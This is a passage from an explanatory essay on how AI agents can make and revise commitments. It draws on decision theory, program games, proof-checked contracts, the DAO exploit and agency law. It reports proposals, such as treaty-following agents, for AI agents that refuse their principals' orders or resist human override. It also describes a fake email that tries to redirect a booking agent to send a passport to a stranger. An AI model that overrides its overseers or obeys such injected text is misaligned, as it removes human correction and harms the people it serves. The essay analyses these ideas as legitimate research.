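The result depends on p, which Alice has to estimate after her discovery. Macé and colleagues mention, as an unrealistic example, treating the two kinds of opponent as equally likely, which puts p far above one tenth. They think it slightly more realistic for her to consider what sort of evolution would have shaped her opponents. Some philosophers favour reverse Bayesianism, a rule that a discovery should leave the relative odds of the old possibilities unchanged. But the rule doesn't determine how likely the new possibility is, which is the only thing Alice needs to know. Macé and colleagues leave open how an agent should choose its starting probabilities.

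A reckless opponent can be rational. He may have bound himself to a principle of fairness that Alice had never considered, like the AI that insisted on 62.5 units.

Closed-mindedness isn't always possible either. If Alice discovered that the rules forbid the move she had committed to, her old plan wouldn't specify what to do instead.

### Taking advantage of an open mind

A normal opponent can predict that Alice will swerve once she thinks of reckless drivers, so he can dare in order to make her think of them. She then swerves and gets −1, although he would have swerved if she had been closed-minded.

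Macé and colleagues accept this loss. Suppose the right probability of meeting a reckless driver is 30 percent and Alice plays 100 times, without remembering earlier games. She swerves and loses 1 each time, or 100 in total. A closed-minded Alice would lose nothing in the 70 games against normal opponents but 10 in each of the other 30, or 300 in total. An Alice who had known about reckless drivers from the start would also have swerved, and normal opponents would have taken the same advantage of her.

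In an alternative version, the agent is open-minded except where this would let someone exploit it. In Chicken, this version of Alice always dares, so she crashes into reckless drivers even though she believes a better policy was available. Macé and colleagues reject this version because it puts too much weight on avoiding exploitation. They show that, in general, no agent can both follow the policy it currently thinks best and be safe from this kind of exploitation.

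They also list reasons why an open-minded agent might decide never to reconsider its commitments again. Reconsidering might take too much computing power, or the agent might fear that it would end up with beliefs or preferences it now rejects. Other agents may also find a fixed policy easier to predict, which makes it a more effective commitment.

Alice can be exploited because she can't tell the two kinds of driver apart. If she could, and her opponents knew it, she would dare against normal drivers and swerve only for reckless ones. At a probability of 30 percent, that would be worth −0.3, which is better than either policy in the table. The shopping agent is closer to this position because it can look up whether the law requires a charge, although applying the game to it is an inference. A shop that has to add a bottle deposit is like a reckless driver, because it will raise the price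 whatever the agent's policy is. A shop that invents a "packaging levy" is like a normal driver pretending to be reckless.

### Does this end the race?

Critics of open-mindedness argue that agents would still race to make commitments, now by trying to surprise one another. A rival could adopt a bizarre commitment precisely because Alice has never thought of it. When she discovers this new possibility, she revises her starting probabilities and gives way.

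The defence is that a surprise can make an open-minded agent give way only if it reveals something that would have changed the agent's mind at the outset. An ordinary agent gives way to any threat that is credible and harmful enough, but Alice doesn't if she concludes that she should have assigned reckless drivers a probability of 5 percent.

That defence works only as well as she can keep the two judgements apart. She has to estimate how common reckless drivers are while one may be driving at her, and seeing him is likely to influence her estimate. Raising it from 5 to 15 percent would be enough to make her swerve. A rival who understood this would try to make his threat look like something she should have expected.

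Alice could also have allowed for surprises in advance. If she had assigned a 15 percent probability to "an opponent who dares for reasons I can't imagine", she wouldn't have committed to daring. Allowing for surprises makes rash commitments less likely, but it doesn't settle what she should do if she has already committed and then learns the opponent's reason.

There is also no clean rule for which discoveries an agent can safely act on. It normally has to examine a fact to decide whether to ignore it, and by then its decision already depends on what it found. It can sort facts by type without looking at them closely, but it has to choose the types before it knows which ones will matter.

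### Agents that never learn

Demski argues that a fixed set of starting probabilities causes trouble even for an agent that hasn't overlooked anything. Suppose Omega comes back every week and asks for another $100 because of the same coin toss. An updateless agent keeps paying forever for the sake of a world in which the coin landed heads, because the calculation that justified the first payment also justifies every later one.

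Unlikely worlds that an agent once considered possible can also distort what it does in the real one. In Demski's example, the agent starts out thinking it has a 50 percent chance of ending up in a world run by lizards, who reward agents for following ordinary decision theory everywhere else. If the reward is large enough, the agent refuses to pay Omega on Earth, even after it has learned that it is on Earth. An agent that has to learn about the world from scratch must begin with a very wide range of possibilities, probably including some like this. A commenter objected that other imaginary worlds might reward the opposite behaviour and cancel the effect, and Demski agreed that the original wording had overstated the danger.

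Demski argues that the agent should treat its starting probabilities as something it can be wrong about. Suppose a designer has narrowed down what people believe to two possibilities and wants an AI to act on the right one. The designer would want the AI to find out which is right and then use it, rather than compromise between the two forever.

Demski suggests that an agent decide how much to revise a commitment by treating the possible worlds as if they were bargaining with one another. In a simple version, an agent has $500 and Omega will ask it for $100 five times. The agent chooses the number of payments that maximises the product of its final wealth in the two worlds.

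| Times the agent pays | Wealth if heads | Wealth if tails | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500 | $500 | 250,000 |
| 1 | $10,500 | $400 | 4,200,000 |
| 2 | $20,500 | $300 | 6,150,000 |
| 3 | $30,500 | $200 | 6,100,000 |
| 4 | $40,500 | $100 | 4,050,000 |
| 5 | $50,500 | $0 | 0 |

The agent pays twice and then stops, so it gets some of the benefit of commitment without ruining itself in the actual world.

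A commenter replied that, for any single decision, an agent either uses what it has learned and loses the strategic benefit, or ignores it and may be stuck with a mistake. Demski answered that an agent facing many decisions can use what it has learned in some and ignore it in the rest. That is true of repeated payments, but it doesn't help Alice, who may have only one chance to swerve.

*Geometric UDT* (2025), also by Demski, turns the bargaining idea into a definite proposal. In its example, an AI thinks people are equally likely to value puppies or rainbows, and it will find out which within three seconds of starting up. Filling the universe with rainbows is worth 100 if people value rainbows, and filling it with puppies is worth 90 if they value puppies. If only the actual universe counts, the best policy is to find out and then make whichever one people value, for an average of 95.

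But suppose that people who value puppies also care about puppies in the universe where people value rainbows, and vice versa. Making rainbows in both universes then has an even chance of being worth 200 or nothing, so it averages 100. Finding out what people value and acting on it still averages 95. The updateless AI therefore makes rainbows even after it has learned that people want puppies.

Demski's remedy starts from what an ordinary learning agent would do and allows only departures that are no worse under either hypothesis. Rainbows everywhere would lower the value under the puppy hypothesis from 90 to 0, so the AI can't choose that option. Demski points out that the method fails when one hypothesis is the exact opposite of another. Any change that is better under one is then worse under the other, so the AI has no reason to prefer even a change that is better under every other hypothesis.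 One commenter thought rainbows were the right choice if people do care about both universes equally.

### Asking only one side

The hypotheses in Demski's bargain have fallback positions, like the buyer and the seller in the workshop, but they are all part of one agent. In a contract, the other side is a separate person who can refuse, so renegotiation tends to leave both sides at least as well off as under the old terms. Unilateral revision lacks this safeguard because no one else has to agree to it. None of the works on open-mindedness develops the comparison with contract law, so what follows is inference.

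Open-mindedness resembles a default rule that supplies the term most parties would have agreed on. A court applying such a rule and an open-minded agent both ask what those making the commitment would have done at the time if they had thought of the missing event. But the court considers both parties and has no stake in the result, while the agent considers its own interests and acts on its own conclusion.

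In the case of the dyes, the company owed the studio 510 for a toy worth 100. If the company alone had thought of a dye ban, it would have wanted the right to cancel and pay nothing. The studio, which couldn't afford a loss, might have accepted a right to cancel in return for its expected profit of 10. A court that asked what both would have agreed to could therefore set the payment at 10, but an agent revising the contract for the company has a reason to set it at zero.

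Even an agent that considers only its own goals sometimes has to take the other side into account, because the best policy at the outset depends on how others would have responded to it. A studio that had noticed a one-sided cancellation clause might have refused to sign. But if the studio had never thought about dyes either, it would probably have signed without seeing the danger. The dental patient, too, would have accepted the promise of Thursday appointments without asking what would happen after a merger. So asking which policy would have been best at the outset protects the other side only if that side would have known to object.

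*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* describes updateless choice as something like cooperating with one's past self. On that view, the agent's commitment has a second party, but it is the past self and not the patient. The present agent can't consult its past self, so it has to guess what that self would have said.

### Threats have targets

The threatened party's consent is a poor test of whether an agent should change a threat. The shops would release the shopping agent from its boycott whether or not the boycott was sensible, and they would never agree to a stricter one.

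When an agent weakens a promise without asking, the person who relied on it loses. Weakening a threat helps the target but hurts the agent's owner, whose next threat may not be believed. So the household is the obvious party to consult about the boycott, and the patient about the appointment. But closed-mindedness can also hurt the targets, since the shops lose a customer over a deposit they had no choice but to charge.

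### Binding oneself through someone else

The closest precedent in economics is a contract that two parties sign to influence an outsider. *Financial Contracts as Lasting Commitments* cites examples such as debts that commit a firm to compete aggressively and managers' contracts that commit it to resist a takeover. It explains that these are weaker commitments than building a factory, which is hard to undo, because the parties can cancel a contract as soon as it suits them both.

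Dewatripont (1988), in *Commitment Through Renegotiation-Proof Contracts with Third Parties*, studied a firm that signs a contract with its workers to keep a competitor out of its market. The contract is meant to convince the competitor that the firm will keep producing heavily despite new competition. But once the competitor has entered, the firm and the workers may both prefer to change the contract and produce less. If the firm and the workers have the same information, the competitor knows they will do this, so the contract does not deter it from entering.

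For example, suppose Alice is playing Chicken and promises to pay a bank 20 if she swerves. If her opponent dares, her payoff is now −21 from swerving and −10 from crashing, so she seems certain to dare. But Alice and the bank together get −1 if she swerves and −10 if she crashes, so they can gain 9 by making a deal. If they split the gain equally, Alice pays the bank 4.5 to cancel the debt, and then she swerves. A normal opponent foresees this deal and dares. Alice ends up with −5.5, compared with −1 if she had never involved the bank, unless the bank paid her for the contract when she signed it.

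Dewatripont found that the commitment can survive if the firm or the workers know something the other side doesn't, because they may then be unable to agree on a cut in production. In Chicken, suppose Alice's car is equally likely to be fragile, so that she loses 10 in a crash, or armoured, so that she loses 2. Only she knows which. She would pay the bank up to 9 to cancel the debt if the car is fragile, but only up to 1 if it is armoured. If the bank names the price, it does better on average by asking for just under 9 than by asking for 1, even though she will refuse the higher price if the car is armoured. In that case the debt stays in force and she dares.

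Suppose the opponent doesn't know about the car either and also loses 10 in a crash and 1 by swerving. He would lose 5 on average by daring, so he swerves. Private information benefits Alice here because it prevents the deal that would have undone her threat, although it usually makes contracts worse.

The outsider also has to know about the contract. *Commitment without reputation* (Gerratana and Kockesen, 2015) studies games in which players sign contracts with third parties, can renegotiate them and have private information. If everyone can see the contracts, the player who moves second gets the best payoff possible from a strategy that the parties wouldn't want to renegotiate. But if Alice and the bank can change their agreement in secret, her opponent has good reason to assume that they will whenever both would gain.

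An AI agent could use a third party in the same way, for example by leaving a deposit with another firm that keeps the money if the agent backs down. If the firm can waive the penalty, a rival may expect the agent to pay the firm to do so. If a program holds the deposit and nobody can waive the penalty, the threat is believable, but the agent can't back down without paying the penalty, even when it meets a driver who really is reckless.

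A third party that can waive the penalty isn't necessarily a good judge of when to do so. The bank gains 4.5 by releasing Alice whether a normal driver has tricked her or the driver is reckless and she should never have made the commitment, so it has no reason to find out which has happened.

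## How could AI agents build revision into their commitments?

Alice's bank could cancel her debt, but if a program enforces a commitment and nobody can change the program, nobody can grant a release. Investors in a fund called the DAO were in this position in 2016.

The DAO was a venture capital fund with no managers or staff. It ran as a program on the Ethereum blockchain, and its members voted on which projects to fund. It began selling shares in April, and more than 18,000 people invested about 11.5 million ether (Ethereum's currency), then worth around $150 million. The fund's terms gave the code priority over any description of it in ordinary language.

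Members could leave with their share, but the program sent the money before it reduced the member's balance. In June, somebody exploited this with a second program that requested another payment each time it received one. If the balance was 10 ether, the fund paid out 10, received a new request while its records still showed 10, and paid again. Nothing in the code forbade this, and the attacker moved about 3.6 million ether, worth around $50 million and nearly a third of the fund.

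The code helped the investors by holding any money that left the fund in a new account for several weeks before anyone could spend it. Ethereum's users spent that time arguing about whether to rewrite the ledger. In July, most of them switched to software that moved the money to a place where the investors could withdraw it. A minority refused because they thought a ledger that people could rewrite was no better than an ordinary one. They kept the original ledger going as Ethereum Classic, which still runs on about 500 computers and where the attacker kept the ether.

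The DAO's terms named no one to settle open questions, but the people who ran Ethereum's software settled them. They are unlikely to step in to settle a dispute between a company and a studio over a toy, so agents that want a way to revise their commitments will have to build it in beforehand.

### Programs that renegotiate with each other

In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024) study players who each submit a program that can read the other's code before it acts. In their example, two AI assistants choose a time for their owners to meet.

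| | First owner | Second owner |
|---|---|---|
| Both assistants choose slot 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Both choose slot 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Both choose slot 3 | 1 | 1 |
| They choose different slots, so no meeting | 0 | 0 |

Each assistant may insist on its owner's favourite slot because it expects the other to give way. If both insist, the owners never meet.

A renegotiating program has a default, which is what it would do without renegotiation, such as always choosing slot 1. Before acting, it checks whether the other program also renegotiates. If so, it works out what the two defaults would do against each other. If the result is wasteful and both programs would replace it with the same better outcome, they play that outcome. Here, both could replace a clash with slot 3, which gives each owner 1 instead of 0.

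In every other case the program follows its default, so it concedes nothing to a rival that won't renegotiate. DiGiovanni and colleagues call this kind of change a safe Pareto improvement, meaning that whatever programs the players started with, it leaves no one worse off and sometimes leaves someone better off.

Because the assistants might disagree about which improvement to accept, in a more elaborate version each program names a set of outcomes it would accept and can adjust that set after reading the other program. A shared rule then picks an outcome from the overlap. Reading the other program lets each one tailor its concessions, since a concession offered to every rival could replace a better deal that some of them would have accepted.

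The theorem assures each player the lowest payoff it gets in any efficient outcome. In the meeting example, the efficient outcomes are slots 1 and 2, so each owner is assured at least 1. The guarantee can be much weaker. When the two AIs that fought over 100 units of computing power divide them efficiently, the first can get anywhere from 0 to 60 and the second gets the rest. The second is therefore assured 40, but the first is assured only what it would have had after a fight. If that is 5, the theorem guarantees 45 units between them and leaves the other 55 to bargaining. DiGiovanni and colleagues show that players can fail to do better than the guarantee.

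The result requires that the programs can read each other exactly, that both players know all the payoffs, and that each is certain the other won't punish it for being willing to renegotiate. DiGiovanni and colleagues think such punishment would be odd, because a program willing to renegotiate treats a rival that won't renegotiate just as its default would.

But making a clash less harmful could make both assistants more likely to insist. Suppose they would otherwise clash one time in three. The owners get a total of 4 when the assistants don't clash and nothing when they do, so the average total is about 2.67. If both assistants know that a clash now ends in slot 3, neither loses anything by insisting. If both then always insist, the owners get a total of only 2. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because it takes each player's expectations about the other as given.

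This device suits the race to commit first, because a program only has to detect that the two demands clash, not anticipate its rival's idea of fairness. It is less useful after a dye ban, because the programs then need a value for each outcome. It would also be a poor way to protect an investment. Both sides prefer a new deal to no trade, so two renegotiating programs could reopen an option, as the AI agents did in the experiment by Yao and colleagues.

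*Conditional Recall* (2025) notes that a player may be unable to inspect all of a program, and that someone may change it afterward. Even someone with a language model's complete file can't easily tell from it what the model will do.

### Promising results instead of actions

An agent can also promise a result and leave open how to achieve it. The travel program that watched for late landings paid nothing to the traveller whose plane was diverted. If it had promised him 40 euros for every hour he was late getting home, he would have received 200 euros for arriving five hours late, even though nobody had thought of fog. This follows the reasoning behind the irrelevance theorem that parties who can forecast payoffs needn't describe events.

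The agent still has to forecast the payoffs, however. In April 2010, ash from an Icelandic volcano closed much of Europe's airspace for nearly a week. A traveller who got home six days late would have been owed 5,760 euros. An agent that had foreseen delays of up to ten hours would probably have set aside 400. It could cap the payment at 400, but it would have to choose the cap before knowing how long a delay could last.

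The program also needs the time the traveller got home. He can report a false, later time, or stop for a long dinner while collecting 40 euros an hour. His phone's location would expose a false report but not show whether he could have been quicker. A message game might bring out the truth, but doubt and retaliation can make it fail.

Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026) developed a system in *Proof-Carrying Contracts* that comes close to this kind of promise, although its terms are conditions rather than payoffs. They argue that it is easier to state what must hold than to list the permitted actions. For example, it is easy to say that a self-driving car must not crash, but very hard to list every situation in which braking or accelerating would cause a crash.

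In this system, an agent can act only through a gatekeeper program called the Airlock. With every action, the agent must supply a mathematical proof that the action keeps to the contract in every outcome possible under a model of the world that both sides have accepted. The Airlock checks the proof and blocks the action if the proof fails. Checking a proof is easy even though finding one can be hard, so the parties don't have to trust the agent.

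In their example, a family hires a travel agency's AI agent to book a three-night trip and get a visa. The agent may commit at most 2,000 euros, send the passport only to the consulate, and book only hotels rated at least 7 out of 10. At the start, both sides choose the AI model and prompt that will rate the hotels. The Airlock holds the agency's fee of 300 euros.

The agent first tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission. The model rates it 5 and returns the same recorded answer when asked again, so the agent books another hotel. Later a fake email tells the agent to send the passport to a stranger, and the Airlock blocks that too. Once the agent proves that it has booked all three nights and obtained the visa, it collects the 300 without needing the family's approval.

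The proof covers only what is in the model of the world. If a rail strike keeps the family at home, the hotel and the visa are still in order and the agency still gets its fee. A hotel can also influence the photos and reviews that its rating is based on. Ciliberto and colleagues accept that enforcement can't repair an agreement with the wrong terms, and suggest reviewed templates for common transactions.

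### Expiry, exit and a safe fallback

A simpler way to limit the damage from a bad commitment is to have it expire. Their travel contract ends after 30 days, and the family then gets the 300 euros back. Nobody has to forecast what might go wrong, because the contract expires regardless.

An expiry date can also weaken a threat. Suppose the shopping agent's boycott policy and all its boycotts lapse at the end of each 30-day month unless the household renews the policy. The household's business is worth 1 a day to a shop, and a false quote earns the shop 5. A shop that cheats on day 10 loses 20, but one that cheats on day 28 loses only 2. False quotes are therefore profitable in the last five days of the month. The household can fix this by letting each boycott run for a full 30 days even if the policy has lapsed. It would still go without milk for at most a month after the bottle-deposit law.

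An exit clause lets a party leave a contract early for a fee. In the cloth shortage example, the company had agreed to pay the studio 85 for a toy worth 100, and the cost of making it rose to 130. The contract could let the studio cancel for any reason by paying 15, which is what the company would have gained from the toy, so it wouldn't need to mention cloth. At a cost of 130, the studio would cancel and lose 15 instead of 45. At any cost below 100, it would do better to make the toy. The studio would therefore cancel only when the toy costs more to make than it is worth, and the company would get 15 either way.

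The fee still depends on a forecast of what the toy will be worth to the company. If a film made the toy so popular that it was worth 300, the studio would still cancel when the toy cost 120 to make, and the pair would miss out on a gain of 180 unless they could make a new deal.

Exit fees work better for promises than for threats. When someone breaks a promise, the fee compensates the person who relied on it, but the target of a threat wants it dropped. A fee high enough to make Alice's threat believable would also keep her from backing down when she meets a reckless driver.

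A commitment can also include a fallback action for cases that look strange. The shopping agent could suspend its boycotts and ask the household whenever three or more shops raise their quoted prices in the same week. One shop that does this is probably cheating, but if several do it at once, something has probably changed for all of them. The agent could follow this rule without having heard of the cause, such as bottle deposits.

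Several legal scholars favour agents that ask their users for clarification. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, discusses training agents to be uncertain about what the person they work for wants, so that they ask. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) treats checking in with the user as the beginning of an agent's ability to handle ambiguous situations. But the user is only one side of the commitment. When the dental practice's agent asks the practice what "Thursday" means after the merger, the patient has no say.

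A fallback works only if the agent notices that the case is unusual. The travel program had no reason to ask anyone, because its data showed a plane landing on time. Shops could also trigger a fallback on purpose, by agreeing to raise their prices in the same week to suspend the boycott. If the fallback is to ask someone, somebody has to answer. *Empty Commitments* gives "A colleague will call you back" as an example of a promise that fails because the agent can't commit the colleague.

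### Who should settle the open questions?

The parties can name somebody to decide on revisions instead of writing rules for them. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) applies Hart and Moore's idea of residual control to people and their agents. It suggests that agents keep decisions that are urgent, routine or dependent on information only they have, and that people keep those that are new, involve values or could cause irreversible harm. This division covers an agent and its user, but a third person who relies on the agent also cares who decides.

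Suppose a courier firm's AI agent promises to collect a florist's bouquets at six every morning for a year. If the florist spends 40 on a cold store designed around that hour, she saves 50 over the year. But there is an even chance that something the promise doesn't cover will happen early on. For instance, the city might ban vans before seven, so the firm would have to spend 4 on a cargo bicycle to keep collecting at six.

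If the courier firm decides what the promise means, it can say that the ban releases it and then offer to collect at six for a new price. They split the remaining gain of 46 equally, which leaves the florist with 23. Her average return on the cold store is then half of 50 plus half of 23, or 36.5, so she doesn't buy it. This is the hold-up problem again, but it now arises from the right to interpret a promise instead of from the workshop.

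An arbitrator might rule that the firm must keep collecting at six and the florist must pay for the bicycle. If the arbitrator charges each side 3, the florist keeps 43 when the question comes up.

| Who settles open questions | Florist's average return on spending 40 | Does she buy the cold store? |
|---|---|---|
| The courier firm, or an agent or developer that always sides with it | 36.5 | No |
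| A developer that sides with each of them half the time | 43.25 | Yes |
| An arbitrator | 46.5 | Yes |
| The florist | 50 | Yes |

The florist would rely on the promise most if she had control herself. But she could then insist on collection at six whatever it cost the firm, and a firm that feared this wouldn't let its agent make such promises. With the arbitrator, the florist and the firm are better off by 5 on average, after paying for the cold store, the bicycle and the fees.

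The agent could decide for itself. If it is loyal to the courier firm, the florist is no better off than if the firm decided. If its developer has trained it to interpret promises fairly, she is better off, but only if she can tell that it was trained this way.

The developer may favor the courier firm over the florist, because only the courier firm is its customer. The developer can also change the agent for every user at once with an update, so the courier firm, too, has reason to hesitate before building its business around the agent's promises.

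These figures assume that the firm can carry out whatever the decision-maker chooses, but another company may be able to prevent that. *Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) models a user who lets an agent act through her account on an online platform. If the platform can block the agent at will, it can demand a share of the gains after the user and the agent's provider have adapted to the platform, so they invest too little. If the user has an unconditional right to use the agent, this hold-up problem is smaller, but the provider has too little reason to prevent security and privacy harms to other people.

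Zhang and Xu therefore propose certification. The platform would have to admit any agent that meets set standards, such as keeping records and letting the user revoke its access, but could still exclude others. This resembles Aghion and Bolton's contracts, in which control depends on a measurable event. Their simulations favour certification in some settings, but Zhang and Xu describe the numbers as illustrative, not as estimates from any real dispute. Somebody would also have to write the standards before anyone knows what agents will be able to do.

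A named controller could still end up approving whatever the agent recommends, as the hospital director did with the radiologist. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) points out that an AI system often chooses which options to show people and how to describe them. An arbitrator who hears about the van ban only from the courier's agent may never learn that bicycles were available.

### Whose contract is it?

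The law affects this choice because it determines who pays when an agent breaks a promise. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) looks to agency law, which governs people who act on behalf of someone else, called the principal, and under the principal's control. Agency law limits what an agent may do in the principal's name and protects outsiders who deal with the agent. The match isn't exact, because a program doesn't agree to the role as a human agent does.

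Ciliberto and colleagues note that the law doesn't generally treat an AI agent as a person who must answer for a breach, though the people or companies behind it may be liable. Damages protect the florist, but if the courier firm has to pay them when its agent breaks a promise, it will want the power to decide what the agent's promises mean. That is the kind of control that makes her hesitate.

Other proposals give the agent a larger role. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) imagines an agent that buys market data for a company and sues for a refund when the data doesn't arrive. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) considers letting agents make contracts without giving them a right to what the contracts bring in. Because such an agent would have no obvious reason to keep its word, the paper discusses the legal scholar Gabriel Weil's idea of rewarding an AI system for complying. Trustees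 could hold the reward, so that the system benefits without becoming a legal person.

This kind of reward would help the florist only if the agent wanted it and the trustees could tell whether the agent had complied. With the van ban, the trustees would have to decide what the promise meant, which would in effect make them the arbitrator.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes governing agents through enforceable contracts, whatever the agents prefer, because people who don't trust each other have used contracts successfully for centuries. But courts and custom have supplied much of what those contracts leave out. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) allows for both giving agents access to existing devices, such as legal contracts and deposits held by a third party, and having developers build new ones for them.

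### Does a human override weaken the promise?

Proposals differ most on whether a person should be able to overrule an agent's commitment. In *Treaty-Following AI*, Maas and Olasunkanmi (2025) propose that governments use agents that obey every instruction except those that would breach a chosen treaty. If a government could order its agents to break the treaty, other countries would have only its word that it would comply. If the agents refuse such orders and other countries can verify this, the promise no longer depends on who is in power. The travel agency can collect its fee without the family's approval for the same reason, since a client who could block the payment could also threaten to block it.

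*Mind The Gap* (2026) objects that the treaty proposal assumes an agent can reflect on legal questions and decide to refuse. If the agent misreads the treaty, it will refuse lawful orders or carry out unlawful ones, and without the override there is one less chance to correct it. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) accepts that agents able to bind themselves could help where contracts are incomplete, but warns that they could also make extortion easier and leave people without recourse when the stakes are high. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios* raises the same worry about threats between AI systems that no outside law can restrain.

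On the other view, human involvement can help make a commitment credible. In *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026), the principal fixes a rule before the agent reports anything, and a verifier blocks any departure from it. The agent handles routine cases and passes difficult ones to a person or other decision-maker that both it and the principal trust. Others can then rely on the arrangement, even if they wouldn't rely on the agent alone. The argument depends on this decision-maker always choosing correctly, which is a strong assumption for a case that nobody foresaw.

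The florist's example suggests that the two sides are often talking about different overrides. She buys the cold store if only an arbitrator can overrule the agent, but not if the courier firm can do so without penalty. An override held by someone with no stake in the outcome can make a promise more credible, because it protects both parties from an absurd result. An override that can be used without penalty makes a threat less believable whoever holds it, and the target and any bystanders may be glad of that.

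A courier firm that insists on being able to override its agent could agree to pay a fee whenever it does. Suppose its manager can stop the agent at any time but must then pay the florist 50. After the van ban, the firm would rather spend 4 on a bicycle than 50 on stopping the agent, so it can't credibly threaten to stop it. If keeping the promise would cost 200, the firm stops the agent and pays the 50. The florist ends up with 50 in every case, so she buys the cold store, and the firm never loses more than 50.

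The payment has a drawback that economists have long recognised in damages for breach of contract. The florist would buy the cold store even if the firm were nearly certain to stop, because she gets her 50 either way. If the chance of stopping were 90 percent, the two would together be spending 40 to save an average of 5.
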